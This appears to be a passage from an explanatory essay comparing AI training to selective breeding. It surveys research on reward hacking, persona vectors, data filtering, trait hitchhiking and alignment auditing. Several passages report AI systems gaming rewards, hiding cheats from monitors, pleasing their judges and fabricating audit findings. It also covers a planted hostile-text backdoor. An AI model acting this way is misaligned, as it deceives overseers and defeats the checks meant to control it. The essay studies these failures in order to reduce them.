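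Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, allowed skills to depend on one another. In their version, a network tends to learn a skill sooner if many examples need it and if the skills it already has make the new one easier. They tested this on logic puzzles, some of which used the answer to a simpler puzzle. When the simpler and harder puzzles were about equally common, the network learned the simpler ones first. But when the harder puzzles were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently by solving them directly without using the simpler ones.

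The same set of tasks can therefore lead to different units, depending on the training data. Minniti and colleagues also trained a small Transformer to turn numerals into English words, such as 21 into "twenty-one". They recovered candidate skills from saved copies of the model and used them to build a simpler model that behaved much the same way. They did not try this with a general-purpose language model.

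### What the choice of groups costs

Researchers chose most of these groups, or the rules for forming them, and causes outside the groups are easy to miss. Habibi and colleagues note that their method cannot detect an example that affects refusal through features other than the 75 they selected. A search for data that strengthen an "evil" direction would probably not have found OpenAI's goblin reward. Kowal and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for, but someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour may not know which direction to choose.

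The ranking of causes also depends on the choice. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods used the same curvature approximation. Habibi and colleagues' rankings for two sets of harmful requests correlated at 0.86 with each other, but at 0.63 to 0.72 with the ranking for a set that included harmless requests.

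A group with a convincing name can still combine opposite effects. One of the 75 features in the refusal study responded both to requests for conspiracy theories and to requests for business email subject lines. The equation gave it a single weight, which counted towards answering in both cases. Two people rated the automatically generated labels for a sample of 25 features, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

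A list of groups can also be short because the groups are large. Kowal and colleagues grouped the examples in the opinions dataset by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. The most influential 20% of features covered 70% of the examples. Removing those groups would remove most of the dataset, including many examples that may have had little to do with the evil persona.

Comparing two versions of a model can reduce the need to choose groups in advance. Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text in response to a hidden trigger phrase. They searched for features that had appeared only because of this training, without using information about the trigger or the hostile text. The features they found separated the planted examples from ordinary ones with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But the planted behaviour was very distinctive, and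 the researchers had a copy of the model from before it was added. Finding groups this way would be much harder for a behaviour that developed gradually during pretraining.

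## Controlling generalization without listing its causes

Breeders changed animals and crops for thousands of years without listing or classifying the causes of any trait. In 1896, before biologists had rediscovered Mendel's work, researchers in Illinois began growing each generation of maize from the ears with the most oil. Over roughly a hundred generations, the oil content of the kernels rose from about 4.7% to around 20%, far above anything in the original crop.

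A short formula, the breeder's equation, predicts how fast such a change will go:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the chosen parents' average and that of the population they came from. The response is the gap between their offspring's average and that same population's. Suppose a farmer breeds only from plants that average 5 cm taller than the population average, and the heritability of height is 0.4. Their offspring will average 0.4 × 5, or 2 cm, taller than the population. The other 3 cm came from things the parents don't pass on, such as better soil. Heritability here covers only additive genetic effects, because each parent passes on half of its DNA, which breaks up most combinations of genes.

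Without any knowledge of genes, a breeder can measure the selection differential with a ruler and estimate heritability from the resemblance between relatives or from the response to selection in earlier generations.

Having many small causes makes the list of them unwieldy, but it lets breeders change a trait further. In Fisher's simple model, n places in the genome have equal effects, and each comes in two equally common versions. An individual with the height-increasing version at every place would be √(2n) standard deviations above average, which is 1.4 for one place, 14 for 100 and 141 for 10,000. No breeder gets near 141, but the formula shows why selection can take a trait far beyond its original range.

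### Selecting on thousands of estimated effects

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard proposed a faster method, genomic selection, in 2001. Breeders measure a trait and read many thousands of genetic variants in a large reference group of animals. They estimate the effects of all the variants at once, then add up the effects of those a newborn animal carries, as in a polygenic score. Most of the variants are only near a cause in the genome, but they still help predict the trait as long as animals inherit the two together.

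The method suits dairy cattle because bulls give no milk, so farmers used to judge a bull by his daughters, which took years. Progress per year is proportional to the accuracy of the judgement divided by the years per generation, if the strictness of selection and the amount of genetic variation stay the same. If daughters give an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation takes seven years, the ratio is 0.13. If a genomic score gives an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation takes two and a half years, the ratio is 0.28, so the less accurate method produces more than twice as much progress per year.

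García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that genomic selection had cut the generation time for the fathers of American Holstein bulls from about seven years to under two and a half. Yearly progress in milk traits rose by 50–100%. But breeders have to keep measuring new animals, because each generation reshuffles the DNA and weakens the link between a marker and the nearby variant that affects the trait.

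### Filtering data and steering training

Developers can also remove a whole subject from a language model's pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as effective as existing safeguards added after pretraining.

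Nobody had to work out which of the removed documents mattered. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also works only on behaviours that depend on a recognisable subject, and a model's tendency to flatter its users does not depend on one.

For traits like flattery, developers can select by internal activity instead. *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, begins with a written description of a trait. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. The researchers record another model's activity under both, and subtract one average from the other:

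persona vector = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

They did this for the traits of evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models with seven and eight billion weights. After fine-tuning on a range of datasets, how far a model had moved along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly it showed the trait. They could also flag harmful datasets before training by checking whether the model's activity on the training answers lay further along the vector than its activity on its own answers.

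Researchers can also add the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, which lets the model fit bad examples without its weights moving as far towards the trait. They remove the vector afterwards.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Penalising the cheats that a monitor detects can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues therefore let detected cheats change only a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheats that the monitors were unable to detect.

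### Keeping whatever works

A developer can also try many fixes and keep the best, much as the Illinois researchers kept the oiliest maize. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on an open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a search could last 48 hours.

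The agents saw how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages, which penalises uneven results. For example, 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. Any method that clearly damaged general ability was disqualified, whatever its score.

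For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations that another model steered toward the failure. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

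Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison with humans is uneven. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of 5 percentage points, the winner would typically look about 13 points better than it was. Plant breeders see the same effect when parents 5 cm taller than average have offspring only 2 cm taller. The unseen benchmark, like the height of the offspring, measures how much of the advantage carries over.

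The agents could succeed without a theory of why a model deceives people. They did about as well in thirty runs where they chose their own ideas as in thirty that started from a human researcher's idea.

### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more than other kinds of training do. It makes high-scoring answers more frequent, along with anything else those answers share. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The breeder's equation is a special case of it.

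change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive if the answers that gain probability tend to show the trait more strongly. The last term accounts for changes in s for the same answer. It is zero for traits that a reader can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

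Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers are long but only 40% of the wrong ones are. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. The share of long answers then rises from 50% to 52% (0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), even though the reward does not depend on length. Soubki and colleagues call this effect hitchhiking.

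To test the equation, they trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect on the trained models. At 50%, one of three runs learned to follow nearly every wrong suggestion, as did two of three at both 75% and 90%. The equation accounted for the average change at each setting to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion.

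Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for a change in the trait but does not forecast it. Calculating ω requires the model after the training step, when the trait has already changed. The three runs at one setting could also end in opposite states, so the quality of the suggestions did not determine the outcome.

A forecast has to use measurements from before the training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 501 billion weights, gives an equation borrowed from population genetics:

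rate of change of ln(π / (1 − π)) = 2 × c × g × π(1 − π)

π is the share of answers that show a behaviour. g is how much better those answers score than the alternatives, in standard deviations. c is a constant for the training recipe, which Reflection fitted on one completed run and then reused. The behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if it is negative, and stays at its original level if it is zero. Reflection measured π and g at the start of reinforcement learning from a few dozen groups of scored answers.

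A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 training runs. Its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best score the model could reach in several attempts, correlated at 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward rules. Reflection used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced habits such as needless formatting.

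Reflection could therefore predict and control a behaviour without listing the training examples that caused it. The equation takes the behaviour's starting frequency as given, so it does not explain why the model initially had the behaviour.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. These pressures are causes too, but they are broad, so researchers don't have to trace them back to individual examples. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

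If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task instead of ten, a trick that works on only one kind gets a tenth as much practice, while a general strategy such as reward-seeking gets as much as before. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

These predictions describe tendencies, and a particular model may not follow them. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made versions of one OpenAI model more inclined to please their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

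### Selecting on one trait moves others

Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use this as a warning about reinforcement learning, where the traits that accompany the rewarded behavior may be more harmful.

Reflection encountered a mild case of unwanted generalization when it trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user withheld information until asked. Beam began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Adding two more automatic graders that penalised this and similar habits made the questions less common.

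Breeders handle the problem by scoring animals on several traits at once. Soubki and colleagues suggest the equivalent for training:

new reward = task reward − λ × unwanted trait

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This works only for side effects that someone has thought to measure, and a model may learn to exploit the measurement. In an early version of Beam's conversational training, quality rose at first and then collapsed because the model had found ways to please its automatic judge. Reflection now collects new human ratings every two weeks, for much the same reason that breeders keep re-estimating their markers.

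### Predictions that don't travel

Polygenic scores are less accurate for people who differ from those used to build them. Privé and colleagues (2022) built scores for 245 traits from UK Biobank participants of British ancestry and tested them on other participants. The scores explained 65% as much variation in people of Indian ancestry as in the British group, 49% as much in people of Chinese ancestry, and 18% as much in people of Nigerian ancestry. A height score that explains 45% of the variation among people of European ancestry explains 14–24% in other groups.

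A score built from genetic markers can predict poorly in a new population, partly because a marker may reliably accompany a causal variant in one population but not in another. Variants also differ in frequency, and their effects may depend on surroundings. A score built from the causal variants would avoid the marker problem. Knowing the causes is therefore useful even to someone who only wants predictions, if those predictions have to work in new settings.

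A training method that works on one model can also work less well on others. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on a wide range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

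Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers had a similar problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. According to a headline on the technology news site The Decoder, Claude beat the human researchers, but the results then "vanished in production". Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck had become designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting to the peculiarities of the test.

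Chen and colleagues' later work suggests that using several different benchmarks helps. When their agents optimised for just one, the improvement did not generalize. But even the unseen benchmarks covered a failure that people had already named and could measure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested over 100 sequences of training tasks in more than 250 unfamiliar environments because there is not yet a principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments.

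### Whether testing is enough

One view is that developers can work as breeders do, by shifting average behaviour, testing the result and correcting what goes wrong. The evidence for this is good for failures that are common and easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures".

The opposing view is that good average performance offers little protection against rare behaviour that could do great harm. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, on inputs like those the model will receive in use. Even that result is unreliable if an attacker searches for the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

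Reflection's equation also implies that training has little effect on rare behaviour. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all answers and about 0.0001 for one that appears in one of every 10,000. With the same disadvantage in reward, the log-odds of the rare behaviour fall 2,500 times more slowly. A developer might not know the behaviour exists, since a sample of 640 answers would miss it 94% of the time.

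Automated audits search for failures more cleverly than random sampling, and developers increasingly rely on them before releasing a model. But in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) cite a benchmark on which auditing systems in use largely failed against models hardened against them. They trained a better auditor, but under their first two reward rules it learned to manufacture alarming findings or assert conclusions it hadn't established.

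Economic theory gives some support to the pessimists. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models an employer who trains an agent in some situations. The agent's own preferences shift in response, which affects how it acts in the others. Suppose the employer doesn't know how those preferences can change and judges a training plan by its worst-case result. If full alignment is one of the possibilities, the employer gains nothing by planning for generalization and should choose the training situations only for their direct value. Under a more pessimistic standard, no training at all may be best.

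Selection on averages can miss rare defects, as cattle breeding shows. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had such productive daughters that about 14% of the DNA in American Holsteins eventually came from him. He also carried a mutation in the gene APAF1 that kills embryos with two copies. Adams and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it had caused about 500,000 lost pregnancies worldwide and cost about $420 million. If 5% of cattle carry such a mutation and mate randomly, it kills only one embryo in 1,600, too few to stand out in average fertility.

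Both sides could cite this case. Selecting for milk spread the mutation unnoticed for decades, but the extra milk was worth far more than the losses the mutation caused. Fixing the problem also required finding one cause, not the thousands that affect milk yield. Breeders can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers.

The analogy fails for the most serious risks from AI, because a breeder can tolerate losing some calves while learning what went wrong. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers have to find its cause before it happens, and interpretability cannot yet guarantee that they will.

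Partial knowledge of causes can still make testing more efficient. Geneticists found the region containing Chief's mutation by looking for stretches of DNA that many cattle carried in one copy but none carried in two, without waiting for the losses to show up in the average. Similarly, a tester who knows which internal feature drives a dangerous behaviour can search for inputs that activate that feature instead of running millions of ordinary prompts.
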